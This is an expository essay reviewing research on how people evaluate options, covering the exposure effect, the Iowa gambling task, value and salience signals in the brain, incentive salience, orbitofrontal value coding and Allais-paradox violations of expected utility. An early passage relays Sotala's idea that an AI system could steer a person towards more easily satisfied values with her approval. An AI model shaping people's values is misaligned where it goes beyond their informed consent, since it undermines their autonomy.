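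Byrnes doubts that we can settle the matter by asking what a person would value after thinking it through, because that question may not have a single answer. When a person comes to like a new way of thinking, it changes how she judges the next question. Her conclusions may therefore depend on the order in which she considers things, or she may go round in circles. In mathematics, by contrast, the axioms determine what follows from them, no matter who does the proof. Byrnes also expects reflection to lead different people to different conclusions, because innate drives such as compassion and the wish for admiration vary in strength.

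Sotala reaches a similar conclusion from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral reasoning. Abortion may feel wrong to someone while she thinks about the fetus and right when her attention moves to the woman. She goes back and forth until one side feels right. Sotala adds that the losing intuition may weaken, which could change her answer to the next dilemma. He sees an opportunity here, because if reflection could lead a person to several different sets of values, an AI system might steer her towards the set that would be easiest to satisfy, provided that her present values approve of the steering. Some people would welcome that, and others would insist on resolving their conflicts themselves.

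## Whether evaluation comes before conscious awareness

An evaluative signal comes before deliberation by definition. Whether it also comes before awareness is a separate question, and "before awareness" can mean several things. Take the woman who recoils from a carton of milk:

- Her evaluation may be fast. She recoils before she has weighed anything up, but she knows what she is smelling and could say at once that it is sour.
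- She may have no access to her reasons. She knows that the milk repels her but can't say what is wrong with it.
- She may be unaware of the object. She feels a flicker of disgust without having noticed any milk.

Evaluating something unconsciously is different from being unable to explain the evaluation. A chess master may reject a move at a glance and then explain exactly what is wrong with it. Someone who spends a month choosing between two flats may never work out why she preferred one. The best-known experiments mostly test people's access to their reasons, so they are weaker evidence for unconscious evaluation than they appear.

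### Liking what you don't recognise

In the 1970s most psychologists assumed that people have to identify and weigh a thing's features before they can like or dislike it. In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), Robert Zajonc argued that feelings need very little of this preparation, because they come from a separate and partly independent system. A rabbit, for example, has to run before it knows that the movement in the grass is a snake. Zajonc thought that people often decide in a similar way and find their reasons afterwards. The psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth told him about drawing up a balance sheet for a job offer from another university. Halfway through she thought "Oh hell, it's not coming out right!" and started looking for more pluses for the other side.

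His main evidence was the exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. An older explanation held that recognising something gives people a glow of warmth. If so, exposure shouldn't make people like things they don't recognise any more than new ones. In 1971 Margaret Matlin tested this by showing people Turkish-like words three or six times, then mixing in new words and asking which ones they had seen and how much they liked each. Among the words people took for new, those they had seen got an average liking score of 4.20, compared with 3.90 for those they hadn't. New words that people wrongly thought they had seen also averaged 4.20. So recognition affects liking, but exposure can increase liking without it.

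W. R. Wilson made recognition harder by playing melodies in one ear while participants followed a story in the other and checked it against a printed text. Afterwards they could tell old melodies from new ones only 59% of the time in one experiment and 53% in another, where guessing would give 50%. They still liked the old ones more, rating them 4.12 to 3.30 in the first experiment and 3.66 to 3.03 in the second.

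In the best-known version, the same researcher (now called Kunst-Wilson) and Zajonc showed 24 people irregular polygons for one millisecond each. They then showed them pairs of polygons, one old and one new, and asked which they liked better and which they had seen before. People recognized the old polygon 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time. Seventeen of the 24 chose the old polygon more often when asked which they liked than when asked which they had seen, and four did the reverse.

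The study was small and its effect was modest. People were looking at both polygons when they said which one they liked. They were aware of the polygon they preferred but not of what had caused the preference, so the experiment is evidence that people can lack access to their reasons. Zajonc also acknowledged that some primitive discrimination between the polygons must have taken place outside awareness, or the earlier exposure couldn't have made any difference.

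The evidence that liking is faster than recognition was weaker. People decided whether they liked a polygon faster than they decided whether it was familiar, but the difference was only borderline significant. In 1909 a psychologist named Nakashima had timed people stating preferences and judging pitch, hue and temperature, and hadn't found that preferences were quicker. Zajonc objected that Nakashima hadn't matched the judgements for difficulty, since people can see tiny differences in hue without caring about them.

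Murphy and Zajonc (1993), in *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness*, came closer to testing evaluation without awareness of the object. They showed participants primes, which are stimuli presented just before the item to be judged. When the primes appeared extremely briefly, only emotional ones shifted people's judgements of unfamiliar items. This suggests that people registered whether a prime was good or bad but little else about it. A short exposure doesn't guarantee that participants saw nothing, however, so the evidence for evaluation without awareness depends on how well the study tested what they noticed.

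### Lazarus's reply

In *On the primacy of cognition*, Richard Lazarus (1984) disputed both Zajonc's reading of the evidence and his idea of what an emotion is. He asked where emotion ends and whether it includes sensory preferences. A slight preference for one polygon over another, for example, has little in common with grief and might not tell us much about how grief arises.

*Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (Lazarus, 1991) argues that appraisal is both necessary and sufficient to cause an emotion, whereas knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. A hiker may know there are bears in the forest but feel no fear until she appraises one as a threat to her. Lazarus also discussed unconscious appraisal, so his disagreement with Zajonc wasn't about awareness. Someone could agree with Lazarus that every emotion depends on an appraisal and still think that many appraisals happen before the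 person is aware of them.

In his answer, Zajonc called his 1980 article "rather speculative" and described a modest claim. Feeling and thought ordinarily work together, but feeling could arise without a prior cognitive process, and so could sometimes come first. Much of his remaining disagreement with Lazarus depends on whether "cognition" includes the quick sorting that lets a rabbit's brain treat a movement as dangerous. Lazarus could call this sorting an appraisal, and Zajonc could call it the minimal discrimination he had already allowed. Using either term doesn't settle whether the rabbit, or a person, is aware of the sorting.

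### The Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that somatic markers help people make decisions. These are bodily states, or the brain's representations of them, that reflect how good or bad the results of each option are likely to be. The best-known test of this idea is a card game called the Iowa gambling task. A player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks. Every card wins money, but some also lose money. The player doesn't know how the decks differ or that the game ends after 100 cards.

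| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on each card | $100 | $50 |
| Wins over ten cards | $1,000 | $500 |
| Losses over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

At these rates, someone who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than her whole loan, and someone who kept to C and D would gain $2,500. The bad decks look attractive at first. One pays $100 nine times in a row before its first loss of $1,250.

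In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues studied healthy people and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down at the front of the brain. Such patients often keep most of their intelligence but make poor decisions in daily life. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, as they do when excited or worried. They also paused the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew about the game and how they felt about it.

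*The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) reports that healthy players had met some losses by about the tenth card but had no idea which decks were good. Around card 50, on average, they began to have a hunch that decks A and B were riskier. Around card 80, most could explain why, though some never could and still chose well. Before they had the hunch, players already preferred C and D, and they sweated more in the five seconds before taking a card from A or B. The researchers concluded that unconscious biases guide behaviour before conscious knowledge does.

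The patients never developed this anticipatory sweating. They went on choosing badly even after several of them had worked out which decks were bad.

The evidence from before the hunch was itself weak. The early preference for the good decks wasn't statistically significant. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) reports that the difference in anticipatory sweating wasn't significant at any stage of the game either.

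### Better questions

A player who answers "I'm not sure what's going on" may still know a lot. She might not think to mention a suspicion, or might be too unsure to mention it. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, therefore repeated the game with 40 students. They asked 20 the original questions and gave the other 20 a detailed questionnaire at the same points in the game. The second group rated every deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would choose if they could use only one from then on. They also said how much each deck paid, how many cards in ten brought a loss, and how large the average loss was.

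Those last answers show what a player's beliefs imply even if she has never done the sum. Suppose she says that a deck pays $100 a card and that five cards in ten bring a loss of about $250. Her own figures give an average result of

100 − (5/10) × 250 = −25

so she has enough information to avoid the deck.

Maia and McClelland also redefined a good choice as one from either of the two decks with the best average results in the player's own experience so far. Early in the game, decks A and B do pay best, so a player who prefers them at card 8 is following her evidence.

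Each time the researchers questioned players, starting at card 20, most could identify one of their two best decks, whichever measure of knowledge was used. Players generally showed this knowledge more reliably than they acted on it, perhaps because some were still exploring or enjoyed the risk. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that would justify the choice. Apart from one man who seemed to be picking cards at random, only one player repeatedly chose well and preferred the right decks while both sets of her figures favored other decks, and her verbal explanations showed that she had still understood enough.

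*Performance Under Stress*, an eye-tracking study of the same task, raises the possibility that the detailed questionnaire taught people to think harder about the game, since it asks them to assess the decks at regular intervals. But the students who filled it in didn't choose significantly better overall than those who heard the original questions.

An experiment by Persaud and colleagues, described by Fernie and Tunney, is harder for Maia and McClelland to explain. Players bet on their own choices, and a confident bet on a good choice was a sign of awareness. Asking players detailed questions made them bet well earlier in the game but didn't change when they began to prefer the good decks. If awareness can come earlier without changing when players start to choose well, their choices may not depend on it.

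Maia and McClelland conclude only that unconscious biases aren't needed to explain how people play the Iowa Gambling Task. They don't claim that players' conscious knowledge drives their choices. A player who can explain a choice when asked may not have used that explanation to make it, because the same memories could produce her answers and her choices separately. Maia and McClelland accept that unconscious processes affect choices elsewhere, and point out that this game makes conscious reasoning unusually easy, because players have as much time as they like and see every result as a number.

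The problem with open-ended questions extends well beyond card games. In a 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that much of the research had relied on inadequate tests of awareness. An experimenter who asks too little will mistake conscious knowledge that people didn't mention for unconscious knowledge.

### What the sweat measures

Maia and McClelland hadn't recorded skin conductance, so players' bodies could still have responded differently to the decks before the players consciously told them apart. Fernie and Tunney tested this with 32 people who played for real money. Half answered the detailed questions and half answered the original ones. Players heard a recording of a man shouting "Yippee!" after each win and "Doh!" after each loss.

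Most participants knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards. Before that, the researchers found no difference between how much people sweated before choosing from good decks and from bad ones. They found stronger responses after losses from the bad decks, but only in people who showed knowledge of the decks. This doesn't suggest an unconscious warning, since those people had just seen that they had lost money. But with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference in sweating before the choices.

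Larger collections of data suggest that any such difference is small. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 healthy participants. Across 15 of them, the correlation between anticipatory sweating and success in the game was 0.22, so one accounted for about 5% of the variation in the other. Across the eight studies that compared good and bad decks, the effect size was 0.10. The reviewers suspected that both figures were too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Neither figure shows whether the sweating came before participants knew which decks were good.

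It is also unclear what the sweating means. In the original game, the bad decks were also more unpredictable. Maia and McClelland report that when Tomb and colleagues changed the payoffs to make the good decks more unpredictable, people sweated more before choosing from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. Bechara and the Damasios answered that the sweating might reflect a bad feeling in one game and a good feeling in the other. That is possible, but then the player needs some other way to distinguish the two feelings. Skin conductance doesn't show whether a feeling is good or bad, so on its own it is closer to a measure of salience than of valence.

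### Which kind of pre-conscious evaluation survives

These disputes don't undermine the claim that evaluations can be fast. Lazarus can accept it, since an appraisal can be quick. Maia and McClelland's players might know that a deck is bad and still flinch from it before they have thought it through.

People sometimes lack access to their reasons, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. The exposure experiments are good evidence that a forgotten encounter with something can make a person like it more. But many of the gambling players who seemed unable to explain their preferences probably could have if someone had asked them better questions. Part of the disagreement is about how much a player has to know to count as aware. *Emotion-based learning*, a 2014 review of the game, notes that the Iowa researchers used "awareness" to mean a broad understanding of the game, and that players in the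 hunch period already had conscious, though poorly formed, impressions of it. A player with a bad feeling about deck A knows which deck she is judging and how it feels to her, and lacks only an explanation for the feeling.

The gambling task can't show that people evaluate things without being aware of them, because players can see the decks throughout. Murphy and Zajonc's primes are better evidence. A stricter test is whether people can learn about rewards from masked cues, which a second image hides before anyone consciously sees them. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported in 2008 that people can, but later experiments failed to reproduce unconscious reward learning. So the evidence gives some support to the idea that things people haven't consciously seen can affect them briefly and slightly, but much less to the idea that people learn what to pursue this way.

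The view that values are built from evaluative signals doesn't require this last kind of unconscious evaluation. In Byrnes's account, valence belongs to thoughts such as "I could open the window right now", and the person thinking them is aware of them. Worley even defines values as an experience. Unconscious evaluations also wouldn't be especially good candidates for values. Someone who prefers a polygon because it once flashed in front of her for a millisecond wouldn't list it among the things she cares about. If she learned about the flash, she would have the same reason to discount her preference as the woman who learns that an inborn aversion explains her disgust at ant larvae.

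### Knowing which deck is bad and choosing it anyway

The view that values are low-level salience signals needs those signals to affect what people do. If conscious knowledge alone guided choices and the feelings were a by-product, values would have to come from somewhere else. The patients' results therefore matter more than the healthy players' results, because several patients knew which decks were bad and kept choosing them.

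In 2005, Bechara and colleagues' main defence was that the central feature of their hypothesis had always been that emotional signals, conscious or not, help people to act on what they know. They denied that it had ever been that unconscious biases make decisions without knowledge. This concedes a good deal, since their 1997 article was titled "Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy". But a theory of values depends more on whether emotional signals help people to act on what they know than on whether those signals are unconscious.

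Maia and McClelland explain the patients' poor play differently. The bad decks pay well at first, so a player has to abandon a habit that has been earning her money, and these patients have trouble doing that. In a simpler task by Rolls and colleagues, patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern and not another, and then the experimenters reversed the rule. The patients could report the change, but they didn't adjust their behavior. Fellows and Farah reordered the cards in the gambling task so that the bad decks no longer started well, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people.

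Bechara and colleagues reply that stopping a habit itself requires an emotional signal. They add that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as other players do, but go back to it sooner and more often. They also ask why the patients don't sweat before choosing a deck they know to be bad, if conscious knowledge causes the sweating in everyone else. Maia and McClelland answer that the damage could have cut the connections from knowledge to both the sweating and the choice.

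The results with the reordered decks are strong evidence against the idea that these patients need somatic markers to play well, unless the markers matter only for breaking habits. But on both explanations, someone can know that an option is bad and still not act on that knowledge. An evaluative signal could turn the knowledge into action, but so could a connection that carries no feeling.

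## Whether the brain separates value from salience

A card player sweats both when she is excited and when she is worried, so her sweat doesn't show whether she likes a deck. Many brain recordings are ambiguous in the same way. If a neuron fires faster when a monkey sees a cue for a large drink than for a small one, the firing may reflect how good the drink is, or only that something important is about to happen. An experiment that offers only rewards can't separate value from salience, because larger rewards are both better and more salient.

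### The test

Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues (2014) explain in *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* that experiments can distinguish value from salience by including an unpleasant outcome. A value signal should be highest for a reward, lowest for a punishment, and in between for a neutral outcome. A salience signal should be higher for both reward and punishment than for a neutral outcome.

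| | Cue for a reward | Neutral cue | Cue for a punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value signal | High | Middle | Low |
| Salience signal | High | Low | High |

One experiment they review, by Roesch and Olson, found both patterns in monkeys. At the start of each trial, one cue showed how much juice the monkey would get if it succeeded (one drop or three), and another showed how long a time-out it would get if it failed (one second or eight). The monkeys made fewer errors and responded faster when either the reward or the penalty was large, so both motivated them. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, the 176 recorded neurons on average fired most when the reward was large and least when the penalty was large. In the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, 135 neurons on average fired more when either was large.

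Other regions separate value from salience less clearly. Bissonette and colleagues found that some neurons in the ventral striatum of rats followed value while others followed motivation. *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch, 2022) describes an experiment in which a sound signaled whether rats would receive a sugar pellet, a foot shock or nothing. Across 139 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, firing rose for both pellets and shocks, and neurons that responded more to one tended to respond more to the other. Some neurons, however, responded only to pellets or only to shocks.

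### Money, faces and shocks

Zhang, Fanning and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, applied the test to people in a brain scanner. They used four kinds of outcome: winning money, losing money, seeing a pleasant face and getting an electric shock on the ankle. Each came in four strengths, such as $1, $5, $20 or $100 for a win. A shape on the screen showed which outcome might follow, and that outcome followed on one trial in three. Participants rated how pleasant each shape was from 1 to 9.

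The researchers took the rating as the cue's value. They calculated its salience as the squared distance from the neutral rating of 5:

salience = (rating − 5)²

A cue rated 9 and a cue rated 1 therefore have very different values but the same salience, 16. A cue rated 6 has a salience of only 1. This let the researchers estimate separately how closely activity in each part of the brain followed value and salience.

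They recruited 29 people and analysed the data from 18, excluding most of the others for moving their heads too much. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, and in part of the left parietal cortex, rose with value. So did activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region damaged in the gamblers who kept choosing decks they knew to be bad. Activity in the anterior insula, part of the anterior cingulate cortex and much of the striatum followed salience instead. Activity in the ventral striatum followed both.

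This is fairly good evidence that the human brain has a signed signal that covers several kinds of outcome. The evidence for a separate salience signal is weaker. A scanner measures the combined activity of many neurons, so a region where some neurons respond to rewards and others to punishments would appear to track salience, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes that the worse something is, the more salient it is. The researchers didn't measure what people attended to in order to check this.

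### Bad things that don't stand out

*Salience memories formed by value, novelty and aversiveness jointly shape object responses* (Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka, 2022) measured attention as well as value in two monkeys. The monkeys learned to associate abstract patterns with a large reward, with nothing, or with one of three unpleasant outcomes: a puff of air, a salty taste or a time-out. To measure value, the researchers let the monkeys choose between two patterns and gave them the outcome associated with their choice. To measure salience, they showed four patterns at once, with no consequences, and recorded which one the monkeys looked at first.

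| Pattern associated with | How often the monkeys chose a neutral pattern instead | First looks, compared with neutral patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Airpuff (monkey B) | 98% | More |
| Airpuff (monkey R) | 68% | No significant difference |
| Salty taste | 88% | About the same |
| Time-out | 78% | About the same |

The monkeys disliked all three outcomes, but only the airpuff made a pattern stand out, and only clearly so for monkey B.

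The researchers then recorded from neurons in two regions that help control where a monkey looks, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex and part of the substantia nigra. The monkeys kept their eyes still during the recordings and received nothing for any pattern. In monkey B, both regions responded to airpuff patterns much as they did to patterns associated with a large reward. In both monkeys, the two regions responded to salty-taste and time-out patterns much as they did to neutral ones. The prefrontal neurons also fired more for patterns the monkeys had never seen, which attract attention without having led to anything good or bad. The substantia nigra neurons responded much more weakly to novelty.

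The study used two monkeys, and only one looked significantly more at the airpuff patterns, so it can't show how often unpleasant things are salient. Ghazizadeh and Hikosaka suggest that monkey R may have come to fear the neutral patterns too, since it also blinked at them. But the salty taste and the time-out gave consistent results in both animals, which is a reason to doubt the formula in the human study. If someone rated a salty drink 2 out of 9, the formula would give it a salience of 9, however little it held her attention.

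The monkeys' behavior also shows that values can't be salience in the plain sense. Monkey B chose neutral patterns over airpuff patterns 98% of the time, even though the airpuff patterns drew more of its attention. And if values were salience, neither monkey would dislike salty water, because the patterns associated with it drew no more attention than the neutral ones.

### Wanting salt for the first time

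This objection doesn't apply to incentive salience in Berridge's sense. It makes a cue attractive and not merely noticeable, so a pattern that a monkey stares at but avoids doesn't have it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the idea to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s Toates added that this power depends on the state of the body. For example, the smell of bread draws a hungry person towards the bakery much more than it draws someone who has just eaten.

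Experiments with salt show how quickly this can happen. Rats normally dislike strong salt, but they seek it out when they lack sodium. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which researchers gave rats a drink that mixed salt with a sour or bitter flavour, so that the rats learned to associate the flavour with saltiness. The researchers later depleted the rats' sodium and offered them the sour or bitter liquid without salt. The rats sought it out and drank it, even if they had never tasted salt while short of sodium.

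A rat that had stored only how pleasant the flavour was in the past would have had no reason to do this. The model-free system stores values of that kind, which is why it keeps a rat pressing a lever for cheese after someone has poisoned the cheese. So wanting something is different from remembering that one enjoyed it. The brain seems to combine what it has learned about a cue with what the body needs now.

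The response to the taste of salt also changes with the body's needs. In rats with normal sodium levels, a salty solution lowered the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons below its usual level, according to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks than the researchers had earlier seen for sugar.

But these experiments don't fully separate wanting from liking. Rats that need salt also enjoy its taste more, so wanting and liking match again once they get it. Clearer evidence comes from animals that pursue something they have no reason to enjoy. Berridge and his colleagues placed rats near a rod that gave them an electric shock when they touched it. Rats normally learn to avoid such a rod. But when the researchers stimulated the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, each time a rat encountered the rod,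 the rats kept returning to touch it. The stimulation had made the rod attractive, though the rats presumably didn't enjoy the shocks.

### What this means for "values are incentive salience"

If a rat's values were whatever had incentive salience for it, the rats with the rod would value being shocked. Someone who accepts this and says that the researchers gave the rats a new value would also have to say that an addict values a drug she no longer enjoys, and values it more as it takes over her life.

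A defender could instead count wanting as valuing only when it arises normally, without lasers or drugs. This excludes the rod, but it still includes someone who can't stop checking her phone, because her wanting comes from ordinary learning. She may deny that she values checking it. A better condition might be that she would still want to check it after finding out what caused the wanting. But that condition depends on her judgement about her own wants, so her values would no longer be the low-level signal alone.

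Liking alone wouldn't account for value much better. A father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby may enjoy nothing about it and still value looking after her.

Byrnes mostly avoids this problem because, although his concept of valence is close to wanting, he identifies people's values with what they sincerely say their values are. So the rats and the addict are evidence against the claim that values are incentive salience, but they don't rule out that values develop from incentive salience together with other signals.

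### A scale for comparing juices

The brain could have separate signed signals for food, money and company, with no way to compare them. Carruthers's account of choice needs valences that people can compare directly. Many neuroscientists go further and hold that the brain represents the value of every option on a single scale, or "common currency".

Much of the evidence comes from Camillo Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, where monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. The researchers found three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. Activity in the first group varies with the value of one of the offers, which is an input to the decision. The other two groups reflect the result of the decision. Activity in the second depends on which juice the monkey chooses, and activity in the third depends on the value of the chosen offer.

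These are only correlations, so Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, interfered with the region. They described each monkey's choices with an equation. Leaving out a term for the order of the offers, the probability that the monkey picks juice B over juice A is

Φ(η × ln(q_B / (ρ × q_A)))

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer and Φ converts any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5. The relative value ρ is how many units of B the monkey finds as good as one unit of A. The steepness η measures how consistently it chooses the better offer.

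Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is 3 and η is 4. Given a choice between one unit of A and four units of B, the monkey picks B about 88% of the time. If η falls to 2, the monkey picks B only about 72% of the time. It still finds three units of B as good as one of A, so the juices' relative value to it hasn't changed, but it makes more mistakes.

The monkeys saw the two offers one after the other, so they could work out the value of each as it appeared but could compare them only once the second appeared. The researchers applied a very weak current to the orbitofrontal cortex during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42. Neither changed the relative value of the juices. Only the current during the second offer lowered η, and it did so in both monkeys without slowing them down or making them fall back on habits such as repeating their last choice. The researchers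 concluded that the region helps to compare values.

In earlier experiments, the same laboratory biased the monkeys' choices with stronger currents, apparently by changing the values of the offers themselves. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* presents the stimulation results as part of a long-sought validation of the idea of value. The results support the view that something like value plays a causal role in these choices. But the monkeys were only comparing juices, which a brain could do without a scale that also covers sleep and the company of other monkeys.

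### Switching the region off

If the orbitofrontal cortex places options on a single scale of value, animals should choose badly when it stops working. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) tested this in six rats that chose between different flavours and numbers of food pellets, shown by symbols on two touchscreens. The rats' preferences were stable and consistent across pairs of flavours, as they would be if each flavour had a place on a single scale.

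The researchers used light to silence the medial part of the region while the rats looked at the offers and chose. Across 50 sessions, the average ratio at which a rat was indifferent between two flavours was 1.649 with the light off and 1.65 with it on. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. Silencing the region also did not make choices more erratic. It did disrupt how the same rats worked for food in a different task, so the method was effective. The laboratory had already silenced the lateral part, which also did not affect the rats' choices.

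Unlike the rats, mice chose less consistently when the orbitofrontal cortex was inactive, and fell back on repeating their last choice or always licking on one side, Ballesta and colleagues report. Gardner and colleagues suggest that their rats might have had other circuits that could take over. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the dorsomedial striatum and part of the thalamus, and notes that interfering with any of these regions also affects choices.

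The brain's value signals may not all measure value on the same scale. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, discuss a monkey study in which the ventral striatum predicted the choice before the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did. They ask what happens if such signals disagree, and whether some irrational choices result from these conflicts. If the signals do disagree, there may be no fact about which of two options an animal values more until something settles the conflict.

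Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices based on value. Some researchers think the region instead represents the state of the task an animal is in. Someone waiting at a crossing, for example, is in one state, and if she steps out, she may reach the other side or be hit by a car. Her brain needs a map of these possibilities as well as a value for each.

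The debate between the two theories was still unresolved in 2025. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) calls it lively and lists evidence against both. Monkeys with damage to the central part of the region learn as well as healthy monkeys which object goes with which food. But after eating their fill of one food, they tend to keep choosing the object that goes with it. This is hard to explain if the region stores all values, but easy if it updates them when the animal's needs change. Some researchers now combine the two theories, holding that the region sets or updates the values of states in a map.

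### The snack before this one

Even where researchers find a value signal, it may depend on what came before. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023) recorded from electrodes in the brains of 20 epilepsy patients. The patients saw one snack at a time and entered the most they would pay for it, from 0 to 200 Taiwan dollars (about $7), in an auction whose rules made honest bids their best strategy.

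The order of the snacks was random, but a patient who had bid high on one snack tended to bid higher on the next. The effect was significant in 10 of the 20 patients. Most of a group of 35 healthy people showed it too. The snack two places earlier had no detectable effect.

The researchers recorded from 166 sites in the orbitofrontal cortex. At some, fast electrical activity rose with the patient's bid for the current snack. At others it followed the value of the previous snack, and only a few sites followed both. The researchers measured the current snack's value by the bid, which the previous snack had already influenced, so the recordings can't show whether the patient also had a value for the current snack that was free of this influence. With that limitation, the results could support a common scale, because the signals for the current snack and the context were largely separate.

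A person with a VNM utility function can't be willing to pay 60 dollars for crisps after chocolate and 50 after crackers, unless the order matters to her. The difference may come partly from how people use a list of prices. But if it is an error, it is a systematic one, so averaging more of her bids wouldn't necessarily remove it, just as averaging wouldn't remove the effect of the gym's texts.

### The case against economic value

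Most of these researchers assume that a choice involves assigning a value to each option and comparing the values. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain may be able to calculate such values but claim that it doesn't use them by default. They use "value" to mean a single number for an option's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on the alternatives.

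They argue first that people seldom need to value options on a common scale. Someone choosing between an orange and a car can take the orange if she is very thirsty and the car if she has to get somewhere, without putting a value on either. When two options are about equally good, she can pick at random or repeat an earlier choice. People also seem bad at using a common scale when it would help. Some spend so long choosing a brand of tuna that the time is worth far more than the money they save.

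Simple rules can take the place of values. In the priority heuristic, for example, a person compares her options on one dimension and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. According to Hayden and Niv, this rule accounts for many well-known patterns in risky choice, including some circular preferences. They also propose that animals often learn directly what to do. A rat that turned left and found food may become more likely to turn left again without storing a number for how good the food was.

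Their other main argument is about measurement. Researchers infer an option's value from choices, but choices also depend on which button someone pressed last and how long she looked at each option. If the value included all of these influences, so that an apple had one value after an orange and another after a pear, any choice would fit some set of values, and the values would explain nothing beyond what the recent events already explained. Different methods of measuring preferences also give conflicting results. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that people often construct a preference when asked for one.

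In the scanner study and the snack auction, people's brains may have produced a common scale because the task required one. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate shocks, faces and money on the same scale from 1 to 9, and the epilepsy patients had to price every snack in dollars. The rats that chose between pellets didn't have to put a number on anything, but they had practised the task for weeks.

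The choices of the monkeys given the weak current are harder to explain without value. They had to weigh the kind of juice against the amount, and the amounts kept changing, so a fixed habit wouldn't have worked. But Hayden and Niv allow that the brain might calculate values when the options are close, as they were here. The experiment is good evidence that brains can compare values, but it shows little about how often they do.

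Walasek and Brown (2023) also deny that there is a universal scale. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, they propose that people can compare two things only with respect to some "covering value", which depends on their goals or present state. A woman might rank a novel above a film for a long train journey and the film above the novel for sharing with her son, without ranking the two overall. They also describe evidence for a universal scale, including a study in which activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with the rate at which people traded money to see attractive faces. An exchange rate between two goods shows that people can compare them, but not that every other good is on the same scale.

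These doubts don't refute people who use a utility function only to represent preferences, since the choices of the rats with the pellets fitted a utility scale whether or not any part of their brains contained one. The doubts matter more to people who think utility measures the strength of a person's desires.

They also matter to Worley, whose model needs a single total. The woman choosing between two flats might add up her feelings about each one, or she might reject the noisy flat as soon as she hears the traffic, without considering the rent. Evaluative signals would have guided her either way, but there would be a total for a utility function to describe only in the first case.

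## How human choices break the expected-utility axioms

The woman who rejects a flat as soon as she hears the traffic may still have a VNM utility function, because the theorem only requires her preferences to obey the axioms. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people's preferences obey them since Allais published his pair of choices in the 1950s. Most experiments test independence and transitivity. Completeness is hard to test because participants usually have to pick an option, and continuity can fail at probabilities too small to use in an experiment.

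### The Allais paradox

The best-known version of Allais's problem comes from a 1979 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked 72 people to imagine two choices with prizes in Israeli pounds, when a typical family took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

| | Option | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
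| Second pair | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |
| | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |

Getting 2,400 for certain is the same as having a 66% chance of 2,400 plus a 34% chance of 2,400, so both options in the first pair include a 66% chance of 2,400. If we change that to a 66% chance of nothing in both options, we get the second pair. Independence requires a person's preference to stay the same after this change, but 61% of the participants chose the sure 2,400 in the first pair and the chance of 2,500 in the second.

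No utility function fits those two choices. Preferring the sure 2,400 means that u(2,400) is greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400) + 0.01u(0). Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0)

In the second pair, preferring the chance of 2,500 means that 0.33u(2,500) + 0.67u(0) is greater than 0.34u(2,400) + 0.66u(0). Subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides gives

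0.34u(2,400) < 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0)

These inequalities contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Even if people dread getting nothing and so give it a very low utility, the contradiction remains, because u(0) appears in both inequalities in the same way.

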